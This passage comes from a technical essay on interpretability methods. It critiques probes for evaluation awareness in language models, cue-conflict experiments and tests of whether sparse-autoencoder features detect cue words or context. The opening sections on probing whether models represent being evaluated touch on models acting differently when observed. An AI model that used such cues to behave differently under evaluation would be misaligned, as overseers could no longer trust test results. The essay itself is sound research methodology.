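Matched pairs avoid the unwanted differences between prompts taken from different sources. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, differing only in the words that indicate evaluation or deployment. For example, one prompt contains "You are talking to a real user" and its partner contains "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They subtracted one side's average activation from the other's and used the resulting direction as a probe.

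The matched pairs still differ in the indicative words, so a direction that detects "evaluator" and related words would separate them as well as one that represents being evaluated. Heidari and colleagues also tested the direction on ordinary user messages and questions from an honesty benchmark, and its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. These texts are not announcements like those in the pairs, so the direction probably responds to more than the exact phrases. But the two test groups also differ in topic, style and length, so it isn't clear what else it responds to. The researchers argue that the matched pairs make such surface features unlikely to dominate the direction, but matching cannot rule out a feature that occurs with the word "evaluator", such as formality.

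The direction a probe finds depends heavily on the exact wording of the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to frame a prompt as evaluation and six ways to frame it as deployment, then placed identical task text inside each. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 directions per model, all meant to represent the same concept. Two directions from the same pair of framings, calculated on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different framings, the similarity fell to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

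Noël also scored each direction on 400 prompts from a public dataset about situational awareness. For four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framing. This range includes both the positive correlation that Chaudhary and colleagues reported and the negative one that Manek reported. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Four models from one family are a small sample, but in two other families, differences between models also accounted for little of the variance, and the framing also changed the sign of the correlation.

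The prompts used for scoring also differed in wording between evaluation and deployment. A bag-of-words classifier separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" on one side and "write" and "message" on the other. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. Noël then adapted the control task to directions, which involve no training on the scored prompts, by randomly flipping which side of each pair counted as evaluation. The resulting directions carried no information about evaluation, but still reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores.

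This also weakens a result from Nayan and colleagues on the same dataset. Their probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after rewrites that reduced one model's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, and they concluded that the model's representation of evaluation had survived. But these rewrites added a fixed instruction before or after each prompt and left the original words in place, so a probe that relied on those words would also have kept a high AUROC.

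Noël estimates that, on generous assumptions, ranking models reliably would take about nine framings, and that adding more test items cannot make up for using only one framing. There is no such estimate for context norms. A researcher can still name each setting in several ways, such as "journal article", "a manuscript for peer review" or "a report of a study", and calculate the setting effect for each name. If the effect is 0.45 with "journal article" but close to zero with the other names, the feature is probably detecting that phrase.

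## Prompts in which wording and setting disagree

The style of a model's answer to a cue-conflict prompt, such as the lighthouse request, indicates whether the wording or the setting had more influence. The method comes from research on image recognition, where one experiment made it popular and later ones found faults that apply equally to text.

### The cat with an elephant's skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers, recognise objects by shape or by texture. Ordinary photographs can't show which, because a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat. Silhouettes and edge drawings have little or no texture, and the networks did much worse on them than people did. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed on any kind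 of drawing. The researchers therefore made images that resembled photographs but in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

They chose 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures from 16 categories, all of which the study's four networks classified correctly. A style-transfer algorithm, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, combined them into 1,280 images. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The measure of bias counts only the answers that name one of the two categories:

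shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9% for shape bias, while the networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are strongly biased towards texture. The bias depended on the training data. When they trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, its shape bias rose to 81%. A language model trained on ordinary text is like the first ResNet-50, because vocabulary predicts the setting almost everywhere in its training data.

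### Preference and reliance

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that when an image's texture and shape conflict, a network may classify it by texture because the texture is more conspicuous, even if the network doesn't need texture to recognise ordinary photographs. They add that the style transfer covered both the object and the background with the texture, and carried over colours and pieces of outline.

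Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. A smoothing filter suppressed texture. Cutting the image into squares and shuffling them suppressed global shape if the squares were large, and local shape too if they were small. A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, 83% without global shape and only 28% without local shape. People kept 76% without local shape. The researchers conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, although a ResNet50 with more modern training kept 62% of its accuracy without it.

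The comparison isn't quite even. By the study's measurements, made with nearly the same settings, the filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied on texture could have used what remained. Suppressing a cue can also fail to show that a model uses it, if another cue is enough by itself.

A suppression test for context norms could start from ordinary requests for research papers and remove either the academic wording or the mention of a paper. Suppose a model writes in an academic style on 95% of the full requests, 90% of those without academic wording, and 40% of those that don't mention a paper. It keeps 95% of its original rate without the wording and 42% without the setting, so it relies more on the setting for these requests, even if it follows the wording when the two conflict. If it had kept 95% after either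 removal, the researcher would also have to remove both, since each cue might be enough alone. The removals also have to be about equally thorough, and a reworded request that still contains "analyse" and "evidence" has lost only part of its academic wording.

### Cues of unequal strength

Geirhos and colleagues checked that the networks recognised every source picture, but a shape or texture that is recognisable in its source picture may not be after blending. They noted that a substantial fraction of the blended images seemed hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a keyboard with an elephant's texture, in which the keyboard is unrecognisable. They asked people to name either the shape or the texture in these images and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.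 Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures. The two cues were also not fully separated, since networks' accuracy on the textures correlated with their accuracy on pure shapes. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that every model's shape bias rose as the background texture became less salient. The shape-bias score therefore depends partly on how strong the experimenter made each cue.

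The lighthouse request has both faults. "Limited third-person perspective" is academic in tone, but it is a term from the study of fiction, so the wording that should suggest an article also suggests a story. A researcher also has to test each cue alone to learn whether the two are equally strong. One prompt would use plain words to ask for a short story. The other would keep the academic wording but ask only for "a passage". If the model narrates in 95% of answers to the first and writes academically in 50% of answers to the second, the wording is the weaker cue, and that alone could explain why the model follows the setting when the two conflict. The researcher can add academic words until the two rates are similar.

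Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured the strength of a cue in advance for a different kind of conflict, between a word's usual meaning and a temporary one. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The definition favours "forest" and the usual meaning favours "hospital". A control prompt defines the word "class" as "forest" instead, which leaves both possible answers unchanged but removes the familiar association. Wang scored each prompt by

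log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the score was 16.78 for the control and 8.03 for the conflict, so the familiar meaning lowered the score by 8.75. The model still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital" in the conflict, so a count of correct answers would have shown no effect. Across all 11 models, the average drop ranged from 1.31 to 2.71. Wang also measured how much each model favoured the familiar answer when the prompt redefined nothing. A stronger preference predicted a larger drop in three of the four kinds of redefinition; the exception was antonyms, such as defining "small" as "big".

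The same calculation would work for style. A researcher could pair the lighthouse request with a plainly worded request for the same story, then compare how probable a narrative opening and a hedged one are after each request. If the academic wording makes the narrative opening less probable relative to the hedged one, the wording has some influence even when every answer is a story. Any two openings also differ in content, so the comparison needs many pairs.

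### Answers that fit neither cue

The shape-bias ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. In their data, CNNs that could choose any of their usual categories named the shape in an average of 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither. Restricting the choice of categories raised the figures to 20% and 30%. These averages give a ratio of 0.16 with free choice and 0.40 with restricted choice, for the same networks and images.

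For a language example, take 200 conflict prompts. Half ask for stories in academic wording and half ask for papers in narrative wording, so a model can't appear to follow the setting just by always narrating. Two imaginary models give these answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Style fits the setting | 80 | 16 |
| Style fits the wording | 20 | 4 |
| Style fits neither | 100 | 180 |
| Ratio (setting / setting + wording) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
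| Share of all prompts that follow the setting | 40% | 8% |
| Share of all prompts that follow the wording | 10% | 2% |

Model B mostly does something else, such as listing plot ideas or asking what the user wants. Its ratio is less certain because it comes from 20 answers. The 95% interval is about 0.58 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for model A. If a judge had to call every answer either a story or a paper, and split the remaining answers evenly between setting and wording, the ratios would be 0.65 for model A and 0.53 for model B. A forced choice could therefore make the models' preferences look different when the clear answers show no difference. It is better to report all three counts, and to score narration and hedging separately so that a story full of hedges counts as both.

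A ratio can also rise because a model has become worse at using one cue, without becoming better at the other. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of images made from the same 16 square patches. The patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model gets credit only if it recognises both. Three methods that increase the shape bias ratio, including training on repainted photographs, hardly improved this score, and the correlation between the two measures across models was only 0.64.

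These pairs are the visual equivalent of the same-words pairs and can be scored the same way. A model would get credit for a pair only if it wrote the right kind of text for both requests. A model that always narrated would therefore score zero, whereas it would get half marks if each answer were scored separately.

The original ratio may still rank models reasonably well. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, tested 43 image classifiers on shape and texture separately and divided each accuracy by the average across models before calculating a new ratio. The results correlated strongly with the original cue-conflict scores. The original ratio is less dependable for identifying which cue a given model favours. ConvNeXt L, a more recent CNN, scored 0.563 on the new ratio, which Heinert and colleagues would call a shape bias,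 and 0.348 on the original, a texture bias. The new score isn't decisive either, because ConvNeXt L was 83.8% accurate on the shape images and 96.9% on the texture images, and its score exceeds 0.5 only because the average model had a larger gap.

### Sentence templates and subjects

The closest evidence of such a shortcut in language models concerns facts rather than style. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. The facts about each subject had their own template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. A fact about a country might read "[X] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [Y]". Because the wording was neutral, the models could learn to link a template with a subject mainly from this training. The researchers then had the models complete facts written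 in either their subject's usual template or another subject's.

The instruction-tuned models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly with the usual template and 40% to 51% with the wrong one. Shaib and colleagues put the typical drop in accuracy at about 40 to 60 percentage points. In the instruction-tuned models, the drop was 37 to 54 points when the templates had their original words, synonyms or antonyms, and 9 to 34 points when a paraphrase changed the sentence structure.

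Antonyms in the usual template changed the meaning of the sentence but barely affected accuracy, which stayed at 90% or more. This suggests that the models were responding to the form of the sentence. But when random words with the same parts of speech filled the template, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%. By the study's criteria, a model that relies on the template should do well with random words too, so the models must have needed more than the grammatical sequence. They may have relied partly on the words themselves. A detector that combined vocabulary and sentence structure could explain both results.

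Shaib and colleagues also report losses in models they had not fine-tuned. On a sentiment task with synonyms in the templates, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36. They couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had been trained on those templates. They also classified a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. This choice creates some of the difference, because variants of templates that a model handles well will tend to score higher than variants of templates it handles badly, whatever the reason.

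The fine-tuning result is stronger. It shows that a model can come to depend on how a request is phrased when phrasing and subject always go together in training. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because vocabulary and setting go together less strictly in ordinary text, and losing a fact is different from losing an appropriate style.

### How far models copy a prompt's style

A closer test would change the register of a request while keeping the type of document the same. Van Koevering and Field (2026) did this in *It's How You Ask*, a study of gender bias. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two versions. One contained hedges, tag questions, words such as "we" and expressive adjectives, which women use more on average, and the other avoided them. The first version was 7 to 60 times more polite, but the responses to the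 two versions did not differ significantly in politeness. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models fit politeness to the document rather than the request.

The more direct version of the request did produce more formal responses for all three types of document. Wording and setting may thus influence different features of the same text to different degrees, which is another reason not to reduce each response to a single label. Some of the difference in formality may come from text outside the documents, though. One of the rewritten requests begins "Let's compose an email together", and the response to it starts with a friendly offer of help before the draft.

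*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), a study of English at different levels of fluency, also found selective copying. It tested 34 models on 5,000 requests for writing tasks, including fiction. The responses repeated few of the requests' spelling and grammar errors but reflected their weaker organisation and vocabulary. A norm against errors would explain the first result, but so would training on mostly correct text. The weaker organisation and vocabulary aren't necessarily copied, because a badly organised request may give the model less to work from. GPT-style rewriting, like any translation, may also have changed what the requests meant. Human raters gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning.

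Models copy style even when wording and setting don't conflict. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues. They compared the models' lines with the original speaker's and with random lines from the same collection. In 62.5% of comparisons, the models matched the length of the previous turn significantly more closely than the human speaker had, and in 79.2% they reused significantly more of its words. Base models generally copied more than instruction-tuned ones.

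*AI Brown and AI Koditex* reports that base models are also generally better at continuing a text in the style of its genre. This may be the same tendency, since the passage they continue is already in that style.

If the story follows the academic wording instead of the setting, the model could just be copying the prompt's style, regardless of what the words suggest about the setting. One control is to write the request in a distinctive style that belongs to no particular setting, such as very short sentences. If the model copies that style into its story just as readily, the academic words may have no special role. Each prompt should also start a new conversation, because Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, found that two models' choices of syntax became more alike over the course of a conversation.

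None of these studies uses academically worded prompts to request fiction, so none measures how often a model follows the setting when the wording suggests another one.

### What the style of the answer leaves open

A model that followed the setting on every conflict prompt might still be responding only to the phrase "short story", or representing the setting without the norm. More explicit instructions would not separate these possibilities. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that asking vision-language models for the "shape" or the "texture" in a conflict image shifted their answers but did not fundamentally change their reliance on the underlying cue. Adding "remember that this is fiction" to the lighthouse request might likewise produce more stories only because it adds a cue.

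If the model instead wrote the lighthouse story as a cautious report, it could still represent the norm for stories. The wording may have had more influence in later layers, much as Laubrock's models carried information about authorship that did not affect their answers. Or the model may have treated the wording as an instruction. Someone who asks for a story in which the keeper "ascertains that the vessel has failed to return" may want a parody of academic prose. The cautious report would then be the right answer, and the model would have followed a norm that the researcher did not consider.

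To identify these ambiguous prompts, the researcher could ask several readers what they would write in response and discard the prompts on which the readers disagree. The way the question is asked can also affect the answers. In the image experiment, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, and Burgert and colleagues suspect that this encouraged them to answer by shape. Readers who had to choose between buttons marked "story" and "paper" might similarly look for those words in the prompt, so it would be safer to have them choose between two sample openings.

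The model's answers are more informative when combined with measurements of a candidate feature. If the model's style follows the wording while the feature still tracks the setting, whatever changed the style acts after the feature or bypasses it. If the model writes a proper story while the feature follows the wording, something other than the feature produced the right style.

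## Inserting cue words to see whether they activate the feature

A cue-conflict prompt usually differs from an ordinary one in many words. A more controlled test is to insert a few cue words into text from a setting where the norm doesn't apply, and measure the candidate feature's activation before and after. If adding three academic words to a request for a story raises the activation almost to the level produced by a request for an article, the words alone are nearly enough to activate the feature.

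Ma, Liang and colleagues developed this test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. Reasoning poses the same problem as a setting, because models' written-out reasoning is full of phrases such as "wait" and "I need to", which a feature could detect instead of the reasoning itself.

### Ranking features and inserting words

Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text, each at most 64 tokens long, and recorded every SAE feature's highest activation in each passage. They ran the experiment once with reasoning about difficult mathematics problems and once with reasoning about general questions. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation s:

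d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / s

s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

The researchers took the 100 features with the highest d as candidates. For each feature, they averaged its activation over all occurrences of each token in the reasoning passages to find the tokens that activated it most. They then inserted three of the top ten tokens into general text and compared 500 passages with the insertions against 500 without. They tried eight insertion methods, including putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, replacing random words, and inserting sequences of two or three tokens.

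They used d again to measure the shift. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.12 on 500 story requests, and a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.16 on the same requests with academic words inserted. Because the groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation is s = √[(0.12² + 0.16²)/2] = 0.141, so d = (0.32 − 0.20)/0.141 = 0.85.

The table gives the thresholds for classifying a feature by its largest shift, and the overall results for seven combinations of model and layer on the two reasoning datasets.

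| Class | Threshold | Share of 1,400 classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d ≥ 0.8, p < 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 ≤ d < 0.8, p < 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 ≤ d < 0.5, p < 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d < 0.2 or p ≥ 0.05 | 26% |

In these 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven, but only 23% to 66% met the threshold for a large effect. The paper's abstract gives the 45% to 90% range for all 22 configurations, but including the other eight, which used three more models and two other ranking methods, widens it to between 43% and 96%.

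### What the size of the shift means

Cohen's d compares the shift with the variation among the original passages. It does not show how close the feature came to its usual level on reasoning. In the example above, d is large, but if the feature averages 0.90 on article requests, the inserted words raised it by 0.12, which is 17% of the 0.70 gap.

Ma and colleagues report activation levels for one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics data. The mean activation was 417 on general text, 550 on general text with cue words inserted, and 558 on reasoning text, so the inserted words closed 94% of the gap. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the inserted words closed only 36% of the gap in medians. A few features with very high activations probably dominate the means.

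Classifying each feature by its strongest response could also inflate the results. Chance probably adds little inflation, because with 500 passages per group the standard error of d is about 0.06, and the largest of eight chance results would reach 0.2 less than 1% of the time. A more serious problem is that inserting any words disrupts a passage. In the Gemma-3-12B configuration, inserting tokens at the start had the largest effect for about 70% of features. The study reports no control with random words, so some of the shift may come from the disruption.

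An independent measure suggests that the test detects a real difference between features. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, calculated how strongly each earlier token influences a feature and how evenly that influence is spread. Features that drew on more of the context responded less to inserted tokens, with a correlation of −0.46. A randomly chosen context-dependent feature drew on more of the context than a randomly chosen token-driven one 73% to 84% of the time.

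Ma and colleagues also calculated a simpler but less informative measure, the share of a feature's activation that comes from its 30 most activating tokens. They focused on middle-to-late layers partly because this share was lower in the middle of Gemma-3-4B than in its early or late layers. But the candidates with the lowest average share, 40%, came from layer 17 of that model on the mathematics data, and 90 of those 100 candidates responded to inserted tokens. A feature can respond to hundreds of different words, which keeps the share low, even if three of them are enough to activate it.

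### Counterexamples written by a language model

A feature that does not respond to three inserted tokens could still detect a longer phrase or a style. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 context-dependent features from each main configuration, 248 in total, and had the language model Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples. They gave Gemini the tokens and passages that activated each feature most. Gemini then guessed what the feature detected and wrote two kinds of text.

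A false positive was a text without reasoning that activated the feature above 50% of its maximum on the reasoning passages. A false negative was a paraphrase of a strongly activating passage that kept the reasoning but activated the feature below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three valid examples of each.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on "First, I need to wipe the table" but not on a paraphrased solution that began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally". Gemini's interpretation was that the feature detected the phrase "First, I need to". The insertion test had classified this feature as context-dependent, so a feature with that label is not necessarily abstract.

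Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. It also classified none of the 117 features it examined from the three additional models as genuine.

Some of the false positives are debatable, though. In one, the narrator needs to check whether a car's tyres are properly inflated, and plans to look up the recommended pressure and work out which tyre looks low. That is arguably reasoning, even if it is simple. The same model, Gemini, also wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict on each feature.

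A long search might find enough errors to fail even a good feature. Suppose a feature responds wrongly to 10% of the candidates of each kind, and the errors are independent. With 50 candidates of each kind, the search would find three valid examples of each about 79% of the time. But three-quarters of the searches finished within two rounds, which would happen only about 0.5% of the time with a 10% error rate. Most of the features therefore probably made errors much more often, although Gemini could also learn from its first round. The study's figures on search length cover 153 features rather than 248, and three of those searches ran to the limit of ten rounds.

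The threshold for a false positive may also be easy to reach. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), for 78% of 512 SAE features, texts generated to activate the feature reached half of its highest activation in ordinary text. Those texts could contain the concept the feature represents, so they were not necessarily false positives. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that small, deliberately chosen edits to a prompt can change which concepts an SAE appears to detect in it.

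### Why an SAE may keep the cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect cue detectors among SAE features. They model the activation on a reasoning passage as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that has the same strength, a, in every passage. The vector g stands for everything that varies between different ways of writing the reasoning. It is random, has an average squared length of 1 and varies equally in k − 1 other directions. The SAE describes h with a list of coefficients, z, chosen to minimise

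‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W are the k directions. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which encourages the SAE to use few features. Because the directions are perpendicular, each coefficient can be optimized separately. The best solution moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than λ/2.

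The cue has a single large coefficient, so it loses little. The variable part has many small ones, typically about b/√(k − 1), and most of them disappear when k is large. The theorem limits the expected squared size of what remains:

E‖z₂:ₖ‖² ≤ b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.9, so it keeps 81% of its squared size for any k. The variable part keeps at most 48% of its squared size if it covers 100 directions and at most 0.3% if it covers 900. The paper proves a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

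The theorem assumes that the SAE already has the right directions, so it does not model how an SAE learns them. It also assumes that these directions are perpendicular, that the variation is Gaussian and equal in all of them, and that the cue takes up one dimension and the reasoning many. The researchers present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments. A model could store a setting or a norm as one stable direction, which the same penalty would preserve just as well as a cue. The theorem therefore does not show that an SAE must miss a norm representation.

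### Whether any feature would pass

The study reports no positive control, meaning a feature already known to be abstract that passes the same tests. Without one, it is hard to tell how much the result of zero out of 248 is due to the features and how much to the search. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features that supposedly represent only reasoning. A feature might respond to both cues and reasoning, or information about reasoning might be distributed across many features or stored nonlinearly.

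*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a positive control. The researchers trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, then tested whether the features could detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another. After they removed cue words, one of these SAEs still detected 66% of the cases, while two SAEs trained on individual tokens detected under 5%. One of those two was a temporal SAE, a design from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) meant to separate features of the context from features of single tokens. Some features can therefore recognise a kind of reasoning without its usual words, but they may be adding up weaker cues that remained in the text, and nobody has reported testing them with Gemini's search.

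Steering experiments offer another argument that reasoning features exist. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports that amplifying the features it identified raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer. Ma and colleagues amplified three of their own candidate features, and scores did not improve. Accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues call these changes minimal or negative, but some are large enough to suggest that the steering disrupted the model.

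Even an improvement from steering the feature would be weak evidence, because steering random features can also help. Lin and colleagues found that steering random features raised a reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 3.6 points, compared with 4.6 points for features that drew on more of the context.

### Running the test on papers and stories

For context norms, a researcher can start with plainly worded story requests, each paired with an article request on the same topic. The researcher then uses half of the topics to find the words that activate the candidate feature most, and keeps the other half for testing. This prevents the researcher from choosing words, or a way of inserting them, that happen to work on the test prompts.

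The inserted words must not change the setting. Adding "wait" to a news report does not turn it into reasoning, but adding "manuscript" or "peer review" to a story request may change what the user is asking for. A feature that represents the setting should then activate. Words such as "hypothesis" and "subsequently" are safer, especially in a natural sentence such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper whose hypothesis about the late boat is wrong."

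A control version should contain equally rare words from another field. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Request | Mean activation |
|---|---|
| Story, unchanged | 0.20 |
| Story with three nautical words | 0.25 |
| Story with three academic words | 0.55 |
| Article | 0.90 |

The academic words add 0.30 more than the nautical ones, which is 43% of the 0.70 gap between stories and articles. Every topic has every version, so the researcher can calculate this difference within each topic, which is more precise than comparing two separate groups.

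A feature that only detects words can also appear to pass if too few are inserted. By Coxhead's counts, a typical 200-word piece of fiction scores about −12 on the word-counting detector described earlier, and replacing three ordinary words with academic ones raises the score only to about −6. An SAE feature cannot have a negative activation, so one that worked like this detector would stay at zero after three replacements and become active after six. Three tokens in a 64-token passage are equivalent to about nine words in 200, so the researcher should try at least nine replacements in a 200-word passage and plot the activation against the number of words replaced.

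The search for counterexamples needs a positive control, such as a direction that separates the same-words pairs described earlier, in new topics and both templates. If a language model finds counterexamples to this direction as quickly as it finds them for the candidate feature, those it finds for the candidate are little evidence against it.

If inserting the words raises the feature's activation, the words can activate the feature, but the setting may also influence it. The feature in the earlier two-by-two example had a setting effect of 0.45 and a wording effect of 0.25, and a researcher using this test could still classify it as token-driven. If activation barely rises even with a dozen academic words, the researcher can rule out a detector for those words at that density, but the feature might still detect a particular phrase or sentence structure.

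## Rewording the prompt, and the cue detector that survives it

Inserting words tests whether cues are enough to activate a feature. Rewording tests whether the feature needs them. A researcher takes a request for a journal article, rewrites it in other words without changing what it asks for, and measures how much of the activation remains:

retention = (reworded article − story) / (original article − story)

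Each term is a mean activation. If the feature averages 0.90 on the original article requests, 0.20 on story requests and 0.83 on the reworded article requests, its retention is (0.83 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 0.90.

The same formula works for the style of the model's answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) scores formality by counting markers such as Latinate words, passives, hedges and connectives like "however". Suppose the model uses 12 hedges per 1,000 words after the original requests, 2 after story requests and 11 after the reworded ones. The style then has a retention of 0.90 too. If the style persists after a rewording that deactivates the feature, the model probably doesn't need the feature to choose its style on those prompts.

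### Checking the paraphrases

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o paraphrase 150 texts twice each, with instructions to keep the meaning and length but change the words and sentence structure. They reviewed the paraphrases by hand and kept 295 of the 300. For context norms, reviewers also need to check that each paraphrase keeps the setting. "Write up these results for publication" and "Tell people what we found" mean much the same, but only the first is clearly a request for a paper.

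The readers should not know which version they are reading. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a blind check of this kind. GPT-4.1-mini wrote new texts similar to those that activated each SAE feature. Annotators then rated 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with real activating texts and texts written for other features. They rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from the feature's usual texts, compared with 83% of the real activating texts. Most of the failures had therefore kept the relevant property, but the features had not activated.

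The rewording also has to replace enough of the words that a cue detector could use. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a probe for correct answers by adding openings such as "To be precise" and "Simply put". The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.926 on new questions, but the rest of each answer was unchanged, so a probe that detected words typical of correct answers could also have passed. Tian and colleagues measured overlap by the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share. Only 3.1% of pairs made up of a new text and an activating one shared five or more tokens in a row, a slightly lower rate than for pairs of activating texts. A paraphrase can avoid long shared sequences by reordering the same words, so the researcher should also count how many cues it replaced.

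Layout should stay the same while the wording changes. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, made six kinds of change to 1,000 prompts. In all 27 SAEs, adding context or a format wrapper changed the features more than editing words or punctuation did. A feature can also be stable under one kind of rewording but not another. An academic tone alone didn't affect Devbunova's probe, but the probe labelled 88% to 91% of deployment prompts as evaluation when the rewrite combined that tone with a benchmark layout.

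### How a distributed cue detector passes

Suppose a feature adds up evidence from n academic words, each with weight w, so its activation is nw. A paraphrase replaces a share p of these words, and a share q of the replacements are academic words too. The activation is now

nw(1 − p) + nwpq

Dividing by nw gives the expected retention:

1 − p(1 − q)

Suppose a paraphrase replaces 12 of the 20 academic words in a text (p = 0.6), and each replacement has an 80% chance of also being an academic word (q = 0.8). The paraphrase adds 9.6 academic words on average, which leaves 17.6, or 0.88 of the original number. The detector therefore keeps most of its activation even though it has no representation of what an article is.

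The formula assumes that stories contain no academic words. If a typical story contains three, as in Coxhead's counts, retention is (17.6 − 3)/(20 − 3), or 0.86. The formula still holds when the words have unequal weights, as long as the paraphraser replaces strong and weak cues equally often and the new academic words are as strong on average as the old ones.

| Share of cues replaced (p) | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
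|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Retention can still be 0.82 after a paraphrase replaces 90% of the cues, if most of the new words are also academic. This is likely when a language model paraphrases academic text, because the closest synonym of an academic word is often another academic word, such as "acquire" for "obtain".

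*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from such a test. Its researchers had a language model paraphrase 500 pairs of texts for each of five personality traits, then repeated their procedure for selecting each trait's SAE feature. All five features met the thresholds again, which the paper takes as confirmation of their "semantic depth". But if the paraphrases replaced "curious" with "inquisitive", a detector that added up such words would also have passed. The thresholds were also fairly lenient. The openness feature was active in 208 positive texts and 113 negative ones, a difference of 95, when the minimum was 80.

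Moving to a layer where a linear probe is worse at recovering individual words doesn't solve the problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that representations there may still be sensitive to wording.

### Rewording into another register

A better test uses paraphrases with a low q. For example, "Compose a section of a journal article that analyses how a lighthouse keeper ascertains that a vessel is overdue" becomes "Write part of a journal article on how a lighthouse keeper works out that a boat is late". Translation goes further, since it replaces almost every word.

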